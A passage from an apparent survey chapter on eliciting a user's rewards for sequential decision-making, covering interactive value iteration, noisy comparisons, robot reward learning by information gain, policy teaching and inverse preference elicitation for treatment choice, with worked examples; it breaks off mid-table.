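A policy's value is n · r. If a dull evening is worth 0, an excellent one 1 and a decent one x, virtuoso sets have a value of 1.6 and the other policy has a value of 2x, so virtuoso sets are better when x is below 0.8. x is 0.5 in one of Weng's reward functions and 0.9 in the other.

Reducing a policy to a vector of counts assumes that, apart from discounting, the order of the evenings doesn't matter to the owner. Weng lists three further conditions. She must be able to rank any two vectors consistently, adding the same reward to both must never change her preference, and any advantage must be able to outweigh any disadvantage if it occurs often enough. He proves that a tutor meets these three conditions exactly when she ranks vectors as if she had a number for each level and added the numbers up.

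An owner who tires of quiet sets after the third in a row breaks the assumption about order. The condition on repeated advantages is harder to accept in medicine. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Benavent and Zanuttini (2018) point out that giving a patient's death a numerical penalty implies that curing enough colds could make up for it.

### Interactive value iteration

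*Value iteration* is a standard way to solve an ordinary MDP. It starts with a value of zero in every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After t rounds it has the value of the best plan for t steps, and these values converge as t grows. Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, run the same procedure on vectors. Vectors are easy to add and discount, but choosing the best action is harder because one vector may have more excellent evenings and another fewer dull ones. Their method, interactive value iteration (IVI), processes each state as follows.

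1. Compute a vector for each action, Q(s,a) = e(s,a) + γ Σₜ P(t|s,a) n(t). Here e(s,a) has a 1 at the level of r(s,a) and 0 elsewhere, and n(t) is the vector chosen for state t in the previous round.
2. Compare two vectors by the order alone. Vector n is at least as good as m if, for every level, n contains at least as many rewards of that level or better.
3. If neither vector passes, use the tutor's past answers. Minimise (n − m) · r over R, which contains every reward function that fits the order and those answers. If the minimum is zero or more, n is at least as good as m. Then try the same with n and m swapped.
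4. If the comparison is still open, ask the tutor which collection she prefers and add her answer to R as a linear inequality.

A simple question is whether r₁ and r₃ together are at least as good as two rewards of r₂. If there are only three reward levels, a yes means that r₂ is at most ½.

In the café, the first round looks one evening ahead. A virtuoso set gives one excellent evening and a quiet set gives one decent evening, so the order settles it. In the second round, the vectors for a fresh pianist are

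quiet set tonight: (0, 1, 0.5)

virtuoso set tonight: (0.25, 0, 1.25).

The virtuoso set leads to more excellent evenings (1.25 against 0.5) but fewer that are at least decent (1.25 against 1.5), so the order of the rewards doesn't show which set is better. The linear program doesn't either, because the quiet set's advantage is x + 0.5 − 1.25 = x − 0.75, which could be anything from −0.75 to 0.25. The planner therefore has to ask the owner.

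The planner can avoid fractions by multiplying both vectors by four, then removing the two excellent evenings they have in common. It asks whether she would rather have three excellent evenings and a dull one, or four decent ones. If x is really 0.6, she prefers the three excellent evenings, and the planner learns that x is at most 0.75. In the third round, the virtuoso set is better whenever x is below 0.8125, so the linear program settles the comparison without her answer. After that, the threshold approaches 0.8 and never falls to 0.75, so the planner has no more questions. If x were 0.9, it would need a second question, with a threshold of 0.8.

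Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions IVI needs to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. A rough count for the data centre makes this plausible. It has 90 states with ten actions each, so one round involves at most 90 × 9 = 810 comparisons. With γ = 0.95, discounting shrinks a difference of 1 to below 0.001 after about 135 rounds, which makes about 109,000 comparisons in total. In practice the order and past answers resolve nearly all of these without a new question, and the original algorithm asked fewer than 200 questions on this problem in the tests described below.

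The method assumes that the transition probabilities and the order of the rewards are known and that every answer is correct. The planner can't detect a mistake, because it asks only questions that earlier answers have left open, which gives the tutor no chance to contradict herself.

### Asking fewer questions

In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, Gilbert, Spanjaard, Viappiani and Weng (2015) made three changes to the algorithm.

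They delay questions until the planner has computed the vectors of all actions in all states. The original algorithm compares actions one by one and asks as soon as it cannot tell which of two is better. Suppose a visiting singer could guarantee an excellent evening and leave the pianist fresh. The order alone is enough to rank her vector above the other two, yet the original algorithm might already have asked the owner to choose between the quiet set and the virtuoso set.

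With all the open questions in view, the planner can rank them, since one answer often settles several others. Gilbert and colleagues tried three scores:

- the number of other open questions that an answer would settle, taking the less helpful of the two possible answers
- an estimate, from the linear programs, of how much of R lies on each side of the question
- a direct count of how many of 5,000 reward functions drawn at random from R lie on each side, with an even split scoring highest.

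All three worked about equally well, with the random draws slightly ahead.

The last change lets the planner treat one vector as better than another even if it might be worse by up to e⁻ᵗ in round t, a tolerance that shrinks each round. Early questions are often about details of short plans that stop mattering later, like the café's threshold of 0.75 when the one that matters is 0.8. The tolerance falls below one ten-millionth by round 17, and the algorithm can't stop before then, so a wrong choice in an early round only slows it down.

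The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs. Each row adds a change to the one above.

| Version | Data centre | COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Original IVI | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Ranked questions | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Small early mistakes allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Together, the changes removed 65 per cent of the questions for the data centre and 58 per cent for COACH. On random MDPs with 300 states and ten reward levels, they cut the number of questions from about 120 to about 40, and allowing early mistakes helped more than ranking. The number of questions also depended much more on the number of reward levels than on the number of states. Waiting three rounds before asking anything brought the questions down to about 25 on problems with 50 states, but the planner then has to keep every vector that might still be best, and there can be a huge number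 of them.

Regan and Boutilier's planner needed about 200 bound queries for the data centre and about 60 for COACH, but these figures aren't directly comparable with IVI's. Both teams generated their rewards at random, and IVI starts with the complete order of the rewards, so its total excludes the comparisons needed to find that order. Ranking ten levels from scratch takes up to 22 yes-or-no comparisons, even with the best strategy.

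If every state-action pair had its own reward, finding the order would take most of the comparisons. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies how many comparisons it takes to recover a reward function that agrees with the user about every pair of trajectories. In the worst case, this includes sorting all the state-action pairs by reward. For 900 pairs and a single step, that means more than 400,000 comparisons if the planner fixes its questions in advance and about 7,500 if it can choose each one based on earlier answers. Starting from an order therefore makes sense when there are few reward levels and the tutor can rank them at a glance, as with the café's three kinds of evening.

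### Are collections easier to compare?

Gilbert and colleagues say comparisons are much less demanding than specifying a reward function, but they offer no evidence from people, because their tutor's answers came from randomly generated numbers. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier are more cautious. They write that the advantage of ordinal rewards is "certainly not true in general" but plausible for some applications.

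A comparison of two collections is close to a standard gamble. Both collections in an IVI question contain the same discounted number of rewards, so dividing by that number turns each into a lottery. In the café, the question becomes whether the owner would prefer a decent evening for certain or a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of an excellent evening and a 25 per cent chance of a dull one, which is a bound query on x. Any advantage of the collections must therefore come from how they present the question. Three evenings out of four may well be easier to picture than a probability, but the owner now has to judge a series of evenings, and might reasonably feel that one dull evening in four matters less than a single dull evening.

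The café question is also unusually simple. With ten reward levels, each collection can contain ten different discounted counts, most of them fractions. Someone comparing two such collections may find a bound query easier to answer.

One clear advantage of collections is that they list everything the planner predicts will follow from an action, so the tutor doesn't have to imagine it. A user who compares single actions may confuse immediate reward with long-term value, as the commuter did with her worn bicycle.

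### Listing candidate policies first

IVI asks questions while it is still computing the policy, whereas the planner by Alizadeh and colleagues first builds an approximate list of the value vectors that could be best for some user, and then asks the user to choose between pairs from the list. To select a pair, it draws 1,000 reward functions at random from those still possible and finds the pair that splits them most evenly between functions that favor one vector and functions that favor the other. The components of the vectors can be unranked categories. In one example they are "sportive" and "artistic" activities, and a question might be which kind the user values more.

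They compared this with the original IVI on random problems with 128 states and five actions, using 50 simulated users. With three-dimensional vectors, their planner asked 16 questions on average and IVI asked 42, with about the same error in the final policy. With two-dimensional vectors, the averages were 2.5 and 17.8.

The saving requires a lot of computation. In three dimensions, building the list took 52 minutes, and the search took almost four minutes per user, or about 14 seconds per question. IVI needed seven seconds in all. Alizadeh and colleagues argue that many users can share one list, but this saves computing time over IVI only in two dimensions, from the seventh user on. The results for four dimensions are harder to trust, because the list shrank from 154 vectors to 32, even though the number of nondominated policies normally rises steeply with the dimension. The errors of both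 methods also more than tripled.

They didn't test the list against Gilbert and colleagues' improved version of IVI, which had cut the number of questions by more than half on other problems.

### A tutor who makes mistakes

Weng and colleagues replace the perfect tutor with one who answers at random but tends to be right. In their version, which uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that she prefers collection n to collection m is

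1 / (1 + exp[ −c (n − m) · r ]),

where c measures her precision. With c = 0 she guesses, and as c grows she approaches a perfect tutor. She makes most of her mistakes when two collections are worth nearly the same, and these mistakes also cost the least.

The planner keeps all the tutor's answers and fits the rewards to them, so a single wrong answer no longer permanently excludes the true rewards. It estimates how certain each reward is by refitting to random resamples of the answers, and it asks the tutor only if the fitted model can't predict her preference with confidence. The planner also doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because it uses *Q-learning*, which estimates the vectors Q(s,a) from experience.

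In tests on random problems with 100 to 500 states, the planner had to ask the tutor about fewer than one in five of its comparisons. The policies it learned were on average less than 1 per cent worse than those of a planner that always asked. But each run lasted 100,000 steps with at least one comparison per step, so asking about even a tenth of the comparisons would mean at least 10,000 questions, which a program could answer but a café owner couldn't. The experiments varied the number of levels and states but not how often the tutor was wrong, so they don't show how many wrong answers the method can tolerate.

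The model has the odd consequence that a planner could make any tutor reliable by offering larger collections. Suppose x = 0.6 and c = 5. The original café vectors differ in value by 0.15, and the owner chooses correctly between them 68 per cent of the time. Multiplying both vectors by four raises the difference to 0.6, and she then chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time.

Her mistakes can be informative too. If she chooses the better collection 68 per cent of the time, the planner can work out how much better it is, whereas if she always chose it, the planner would learn only that it was better. Drago and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model, the most efficient questions for recovering rewards are therefore about nearly equal trajectories, where her answer is close to a coin toss. They suggest that this may be a limitation of the model. Estimating how often she chooses each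 option also requires asking the same question many times, and a person would probably remember her earlier answers.

### Advice about actions and outcomes

A user can also volunteer information. Benavent and Zanuttini study a planner that shows the user its minimax regret policy, after which she points out what she would do instead. In *optimal action advice*, she names the best action in a state. They also propose *gain-risk successor advice*, in which she adds the outcome she hopes for.

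In one of their examples, a satnav chooses road X because it is shorter than road Y. If the driver only tells it to take Y, it will, but it will switch back to X at the first opportunity. If she adds that she hopes to see the canyon, it can infer that the view matters to her, even allowing for the chance of rain, and stay on Y until she has seen it.

Formally, the outcome she names is the state t with the largest

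P(t|s,a) V(t) + (1 − P(t|s,a)) V_min,

where V_min is the value of the worst state. In a lottery with a 1/4 chance of winning 100 and a 1/2 chance of winning 10, she hopes for the 100, since 25 is more than 5. If the top prize were 15, she would hope for the 10, since 3.75 is less than 5. She would buy a cheap ticket in either case, so the outcome she names tells the planner something about the prizes that her decision to play does not.

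Benavent and Zanuttini tested both kinds of advice on random problems with 20 to 50 states. For two thirds of the states, the planner was given only the range of possible rewards, −1,000 to 1,000. A simulated user worked out her advice from the true rewards. In some runs she gave all of it at once, and in others she gave one piece in each of ten rounds and saw a revised policy after each piece. In the ten-round runs, she chose which state to advise on by one of Regan and Boutilier's rules, either halve the largest gap or the current-solution rule.

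Bound queries reduced max regret more, but advice reduced the user's true regret more. When the user gave one piece of advice at a time, the kind of advice made hardly any difference. When the user gave it all at once, naming the outcome helped much more than naming the action alone. Fewer than ten pieces of advice given one at a time led to better policies than an average of 17 pieces of action advice given together, presumably because later advice could address the policy's remaining faults.

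The results also depended on the structure of the problem. On a grid where the robot had to walk to a goal, naming the outcome added nothing, because it was nearly always the next square. In a diamond-shaped problem, every shortest route to the goal passed through one of several states with unknown rewards. Giving advice one piece at a time worked badly there, and Benavent and Zanuttini attribute this to the selection rules, which rarely went beyond the planner's current route. Giving all the advice at once, with outcomes named, worked very well.

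They chose kinds of advice they considered natural for people but didn't ask any people. They also simulated a user who knew the best action in every state. A driver on familiar roads may come close to that, but a caregiver who knew exactly when to prompt would have little need for a planner.

### Comparing whole policies

The bound on IVI's questions grows with the size of the MDP, but the number of questions doesn't have to depend on the number of states. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) consider a user with k objectives, such as travel time, traffic and scenery. The planner knows how much each action contributes to each objective but not how the user weighs the objectives. The user compares whole policies, each of which is again represented by a vector of k totals.

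The planner first computes the best policy for each objective on its own and finds her favourite among them with k − 1 comparisons. It then adds policies whose vectors point in new directions and measures each one against the favourite. It offers her a gamble that runs the better of the two policies with probability p and otherwise does nothing, and adjusts p until she likes the gamble and the other policy equally. These probabilities give the policies' relative values, which the planner uses to solve a set of linear equations for her weights.

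This takes on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons, where ε is the smallest difference in value that she can notice. Most are standard gambles with whole policies as prizes, so they are probably no easier for people than other gambles. The guarantee is also loose, because the possible loss shrinks only with the cube root of ε. To halve the possible loss, she would have to notice differences one eighth as large, and asking more questions wouldn't help. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better guarantee is possible.

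*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats comparisons of two policies as one of several kinds of feedback that define a feasible reward set. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) allows four possible answers to a comparison instead of two. This makes fitting the rewards harder because the search can get stuck at a local optimum.

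Shao and colleagues represent each policy by at most k + 1 trajectories with probabilities attached, chosen so that their average totals match the policy's exactly. A policy written out as an action for every state would mean little to most users. A single example trip from each policy could mislead them, because a policy that alternates between good and bad trips could look better or worse than a consistently mediocre one, depending on the trip shown. A larger random sample might still leave out a rare crash.

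One of their examples is a trip to the airport. The drive takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so a user in their model who cares only about travel time prefers to drive. A traveller with a plane to catch would probably take the subway, and the model can represent that preference only if missing the plane counts as a separate objective.

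## A robot arm that learns what its user cares about

A user who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table has to keep the mug upright and close to the table while avoiding a laptop and a person. She will probably do some of these things better than others. If her example paths pass the person at widely varying distances, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't mind how close it gets or was concentrating on the mug. To find out, Merker and colleagues' robot asks comparison queries about whatever she seems to have neglected. It keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of a feasible reward set, and picks the question whose answer should be most informative.

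### From a feasible set to a belief

A *feature* φᵢ is a measurable aspect of a state, such as the distance from the mug to the person. The reward is a weighted sum of features,

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each weight wᵢ expresses how much the user cares about feature i. The total reward of a path is w times the features added up along it. The coffee task has eight features, so its reward dimension is eight, however many positions the arm can take.

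A planner could describe what it knows about w by linear inequalities, as in the earlier cases. Merker and colleagues instead use a *belief* P(w), which gives every possible list of weights a probability. An answer from the user changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) P(w).

As with the unreliable tutor, a wrong answer doesn't permanently rule out the true weights, and the robot can plan with the average weights. But the designer has to supply a prior and a model of how the user answers.

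A neural network that computes the reward has far more than eight weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) handles this by training the network on a few answers, finding the main directions in which its weights moved, and keeping a belief over those directions only.

### Reading rewards from behaviour

The robot's first belief about the rewards comes from the user's demonstrations, through inverse reinforcement learning, a form of elicitation in which the user answers by acting. If she always acted optimally, her actions would give linear inequalities in the rewards, as the commuter's repairs did. But many different rewards would satisfy these inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere, which satisfies them whatever she does.

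Because people also make mistakes, most current methods assume that the user is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she chooses a path with probability proportional to exp(β w · φ(path)). Here β measures her precision, as c did for the unreliable tutor. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own βᵢ to represent how much attention she pays to it:

P(path | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ).

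Each weight appears only in the product βᵢwᵢ. If the user pays no attention to her distance from the person, the β for that distance is zero, and every value of the weight fits her demonstrations equally well. More analysis of the same demonstrations can't show whether she cares about the distance but overlooked it, or doesn't care about it.

The robot can at least detect which features the user neglected in her demonstrations. A feature she controls carefully takes similar values in all of them, while a neglected one varies widely. How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so the robot compares the variation in her demonstrations with that in simulated paths from policies that optimise the feature and policies that ignore it. The robot separately uses a language model to identify which features matter to the task, since irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on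 the table, will also vary widely.

In that first paper, the robot told the user which features it was unsure about and asked for more demonstrations. In the follow-up, it asked for comparisons instead, because the user had already had trouble demonstrating those features.

### Discarding misleading evidence

The robot starts from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) approximation to the belief that the demonstrations produced, and then edits it for three groups of features.

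| Features | Example | Belief about their weights before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Distance to the person | Flat, with no value favoured |
| Irrelevant | Distance to the apple | Concentrated near zero |

Flattening the belief about neglected features discards misleading evidence. A robot that kept this evidence might start out fairly sure that the person didn't matter and use its first few questions to correct the error.

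The robot asks the language model ten times about each feature. If most replies call a feature irrelevant, the robot holds that feature's weight near zero, more tightly when more of the replies agree. The prompt asks what "a typical human" would consider necessary, so the robot is more likely to start with too little weight on a user's unusual concern.

### One noisy answer, worked by hand

For comparisons, Merker and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, again with a separate β for each feature. In a constructed example, every β is 1 and the demonstrations have shown that the laptop's weight is 0.4 per centimetre of distance. The person's weight is either 0 or 0.8, with equal probability. Compared with path B, path A keeps the mug 5 cm farther from the person and 5 cm closer to the laptop. The difference in reward is therefore

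5w − 5 × 0.4 = 5w − 2,

which is −2 if the user doesn't care about the person and +2 if she does. She chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 in the first case and 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 in the second.

Suppose she chooses A. The probability that the weight is 0.8 becomes

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

The average weight rises from 0.4, where the two paths were tied, to 0.70, so the robot now prefers A. The probability that the weight is 0 is still 0.12. If the robot asked the question again, the same answer would reduce that probability to 0.02, and the opposite answer would return it to 0.5.

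### Choosing the next question by information gain

The robot chooses the question with the highest *mutual information*, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about w. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, the source of this rule for robots, show that the same quantity can be written as

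information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (user's own uncertainty about the answer).

In the example, the robot has no idea which path the user will choose, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. She chooses the path she prefers only 88 per cent of the time, so 0.53 bits of uncertainty would remain even if the robot knew her preference. The question therefore gains the robot 0.47 bits. If the paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, the robot can already predict her choice as well as she can, and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the paths are identical. Doubling both differences to 10 cm makes her almost certain to choose the path she prefers, whichever it is, and raises the gain to 0.87 bits.

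The second term favours questions that are easy to answer. An older rule, volume removal, selects questions to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible, without accounting for how unsure the user may be about the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is optimal under that rule. In practice, the rule tends to produce questions such as whether the robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

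This preference for easy questions is compatible with the finding of Drago and colleagues that nearly equal trajectories are the most efficient for recovering rewards, because the two results apply at different stages. While the belief is broad, a good question is one that different plausible users would each answer confidently but differently. Once the belief is narrow, the best questions compare paths with nearly equal rewards but very different features.

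Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping rule. Each question has a cost, and the robot stops asking when no remaining question has an information gain greater than its cost. The cost is difficult to set because it has to be in bits. A designer may be able to say that a minute of the user's time is worth one spilled coffee in a thousand, but would find it hard to say how many bits that minute is worth.

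### Telling the user what to look at

Before asking a question, the robot can tell the user that it is uncertain about the distance to the person and ask her to focus on that distance. When it interprets her answer, it sets β to zero for all other features.

With the explanation, the user's answer shows more clearly whether she cares about the person, but it reveals less about how she would trade distance from the person against the laptop. In the example, a user who looks only at the person chooses A with probability 0.88 if her weight on that distance is 0.4 and 0.98 if it is 0.8. Without the explanation, the probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.88. Her answer also can't correct the language model if it has wrongly excluded a feature.

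### Simulated users

Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and an arm carrying a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then answered comparison queries. The robot ranked the paths in a test set, and its score was the true reward of its top 20, relative to the range of rewards available.

Over all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the edited prior beat the standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The standard method also chose questions by information gain but started from the unedited belief. The largest advantage, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in the stove task, when the user had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed.

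Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding the misleading evidence about neglected features accounted for much of the improvement. The robot did worse when it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, because it then discarded good evidence.

Explanations made little difference when the user's teaching had neglected two features. When it had neglected only one, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot limits the length of w to 1, so as focused answers increased the weight of the neglected feature, the weights of the well-taught ones had to shrink.

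### The user study

Twelve people, with an average age of 24, then took part in a study of the coffee task. Each tried all four combinations of the edited or unedited prior and questions with or without an explanation. In each condition, they answered ten questions after demonstrations that neglected the laptop and ten after demonstrations that neglected the person.

The explanations and the prior both improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Used alone, they helped about equally. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was about 25 without explanations and 17 with them. The prior made no difference to these ratings.

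Participants did not clearly prefer any of the four versions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Both comments are consistent with the worked example, in which information about trade-offs is lost.

The effects were large for such a small group, but the study tested the method under favourable conditions. The robot always knew which feature had been neglected. Every participant started from the same demonstrations, which a simulated user had provided. The experimenters also told participants the four goals of the task and showed them three good paths before each condition. The results therefore show how well people can pass on preferences they have been given, but not whether the robot can discover private preferences that people have never put into words.

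The evidence for using comparisons instead of more demonstrations comes from a different group of 12 people, in the first paper, who had guided the arm by hand. They rated the physical demand of guiding it at 32 out of 100, against 4 for the comparisons. The difference in overall workload was smaller, 24 against 17, and could easily be due to chance.

Finally, a real arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The learning took place in simulation, and the arm's only role was to carry out the highest-ranked paths. After ten questions, the edited prior led to paths that avoided both the cat and the stove, whichever one the demonstrations had neglected. With the standard method, the knife passed closer to the neglected one.

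### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

A robot can also choose the situations in which it asks the user for a demonstration. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) distinguish two aims for such requests. One is to learn the reward, for example to understand what motivates a mouse in a maze. The other is to produce a policy that performs well. For the second aim, they seek a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the current belief. This resembles a limit on max regret, except that the planner may ignore the least likely rewards.

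The method compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative and sorts the loss into three classes: zero, below ε(1 − γ), or larger. A policy that never loses more than ε(1 − γ) in a single step can't lose more than ε in total, since the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The robot then asks for the demonstration that should reveal most about these classes. A second version multiplies each loss by how often the policy visits the state, much as the current-solution rule in the data centre weighted each gap by visits.

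An earlier rule was to request demonstrations where the user's next action was hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid containing a "jail" that no action can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the simulated user chose at random, and the robot kept requesting demonstrations in the jail without learning anything. Like volume removal, the rule did not distinguish the robot's uncertainty from the user's.

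In a grid of 100 states with only two possible starting points, the version weighted by visits reached zero regret within 50 requests, each for a single action. It did much better than methods that tried to learn the whole reward function. In a smaller grid where the process could start anywhere, the two approaches led to about equally good policies.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of requests, but it is far too loose to be useful for planning. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion requests.

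### Policy teaching

An earlier way to actively learn a user's preferences from her behaviour is to change her incentives and observe how she responds. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) give the example of parents who want their child to come straight home from school instead of stopping at the park. The parents can offer limited rewards, such as a snack or more television, but don't know how much he likes the park. Zhang and Parkes's method avoids asking him directly because such questions are intrusive and nobody can make him answer.

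Ignoring discounting, suppose the parents offer a snack worth 1 and the child still goes to the park. He must then value the park at least 1 more than home. If an offer worth 2 brings him home, the difference is at most 2. Each offer works like a bound query that he answers through his behaviour.

The general algorithm picks a reward function that fits everything the child has done so far and under which some affordable incentive would improve on the best result yet. The parents offer that incentive and observe what he does. If he behaves as predicted, they have found a better incentive. If he doesn't, the guess was wrong, and his behaviour adds new inequalities that the reward function must satisfy. The search ends when no remaining reward function would allow further improvement, which can happen while much of what he likes is still unknown. In simulations with up to 16 states, the best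 version needed fewer than seven rounds on average.

The method assumes that the child responds to each offer without thinking about the next one. A child who noticed that lingering at the park led to bigger snacks would have a reason to linger, and his parents would overestimate how much he liked being there.

### Should a question reduce uncertainty or improve the decision?

In policy teaching, only information that could lead to a better result matters, whereas information gain counts every bit about the weights equally. In the household robot example, under the uniform prior, "Is r at least 1?" yields a full bit and "Is r at least 5/9?" only 0.85 bits. A robot using information gain would therefore ask the first, although the second raises expected value almost three times as much. A question that halved the cellar's range would also yield a full bit but wouldn't raise expected value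 at all.

The same thing happens in robotics because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. Their robot therefore considers pairs of paths that are each optimal for some plausible weights, and shows the user the pair for which choosing the wrong path would matter most. This extends Regan and Boutilier's regret-based approach to users who make mistakes. In simulation, the robot learned faster than methods that targeted the weights, and its questions were easier because one path was clearly better than the other.

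Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, choose questions directly by value of information. Their robot can ask one question with k options. They show that it loses nothing by offering only policies it might actually follow, since each option can be replaced by the policy the robot would adopt if the user chose it. The best menu maximises

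Σᵣ P(r) × (value under r of the best policy on the menu).

In the house, a menu of tidying and the garden scores 9.69. The robot expects 9 without asking, and the menu adds 0.69, which is the full gain from knowing r.

The algorithm starts with the policy that is best on average and repeatedly adds the policy that most improves the menu. A menu of two policies built this way is guaranteed to reach at least 75 per cent of the best possible score. Whole policies are hard to compare, so the robot then looks for a question about short trajectories whose answer best predicts which policy the user would have picked.

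The tests used a robot that collects rocks on a grid, with five or ten candidate reward functions. When the question had two options, the method beat rules designed to change the belief as much as possible or to show trajectories that differed as much as possible. The advantage grew when one candidate offered much larger rewards than the others, and shrank as the number of options increased.

In a driving example, the useful question was whether the user wanted to hit other cars. The rule based on the greatest difference instead compared the far left lane with the far right, which distinguished between two kinds of careful driver.

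When the robot could ask a series of two-option questions, the belief-changing rule caught up and could do better. With ten candidates, three or four questions that each rule out half of those remaining are enough to identify the right one, so the robot has less need to be selective. However, the simulated user made no mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues left noisy answers for later work.

Working with uncertainty about the reward also takes less computation than estimating how that uncertainty affects decisions, which usually requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards. And a reward function may be needed for more than one task, so weights that don't affect how the arm carries coffee might matter when it carries a knife.

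Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a compromise. The designer chooses a measure of how similarly two reward functions behave, for instance whether they rank the same paths in the same order. The robot then asks the question that should leave the remaining plausible rewards most alike on that measure. Choosing questions by information gain is a special case of this method. In one simulated feeding task, the robot asked its questions on one type of arm but had to use the answers on another, and the new method learned more from the same number of questions than information gain did. It also did better in an artificial test and in a test on the quality of online comments. In the comments test, however, the version designed for one measure also did best on another, so choosing the right measure is not straightforward.

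The same dispute has arisen over language models. Developers often train these by fitting a reward model to people's comparisons and then training the language model to score well on it. *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues that comparisons chosen to improve the reward model may be wasted, because training on a better reward model may not produce a better language model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses comparisons to improve the reward model, but leaves open how this improvement relates to the quality of the language model.

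The experiments suggest that choosing questions that could change the robot's decisions matters most when the robot can ask only a few questions and much of the reward can't affect what it does. The coffee task meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because the edited prior already keeps most questions away from the apple and the other irrelevant objects.

### Better comparisons and other people's answers

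Even a good rule for choosing questions is limited by the comparisons available. In the knife experiment, few of the stored paths stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so questions that would teach the robot to balance the two were rare. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes a robot that generates new comparisons instead. The robot draws several very different sets of weights from its belief, works out the best route for each, and picks the pair of routes with the highest information gain. It also imagines changes to the surroundings, such as turning grass into gravel, to find settings where comparing routes would reveal more.

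In tests on grids and street maps, this method learned the weights with fewer questions than two existing methods, and the learned rewards worked better in new places. Every option in a question is a route the robot would take for some plausible user, so the questions are closer to real decisions, although the method still scores them by information gain. It assumes that the user's weights are the same on an imaginary street as on a real one.

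A system can also use other people's preferences to predict a new user's. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an AI assistant that has to find out how a new user wants a question answered. The assistant learns from the complete preferences of earlier users which preferences tend to go together. For instance, someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too. The assistant then asks the new user up to five questions, chosen by information gain, and predicts the rest of their preferences.

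With simulated users, the assistant's answers matched their preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a system that had learned what to ask by trial and error. Most of the improvement came from the patterns learned from earlier users. Choosing each question in light of the previous answers saved only about one question per conversation.

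## Medical treatment: offering choices instead of asking for exact rewards

A drug for schizophrenia may control symptoms well but cause a lot of weight gain, and patients differ in how much weight gain they would accept for better symptom control. With the planners in the earlier cases, each patient would answer questions until the planner could recommend a treatment. Alternatively, the planner can work out which treatments are good enough to offer, and the patient and her doctor can choose among them.

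### Antipsychotic drugs for every set of priorities

*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) proposes *inverse preference elicitation*, which finds the preferences that would make each treatment the best choice. The paper argues against eliciting the patient's preferences first, because accurate answers are hard to get and take up her time, and because a single recommendation doesn't show her whether a slightly different answer would have led to another drug.

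*Inverse Preference Elicitation for Sequential Decision Making* (Lizotte, 2011) gives a small example with four treatments, here called A to D. A patient gives controlling her weight a priority w between 0 and 1, so her reward is (1 − w) × symptom relief + w × weight control.

| Treatment | Symptom relief | Weight control | Reward | Best when |
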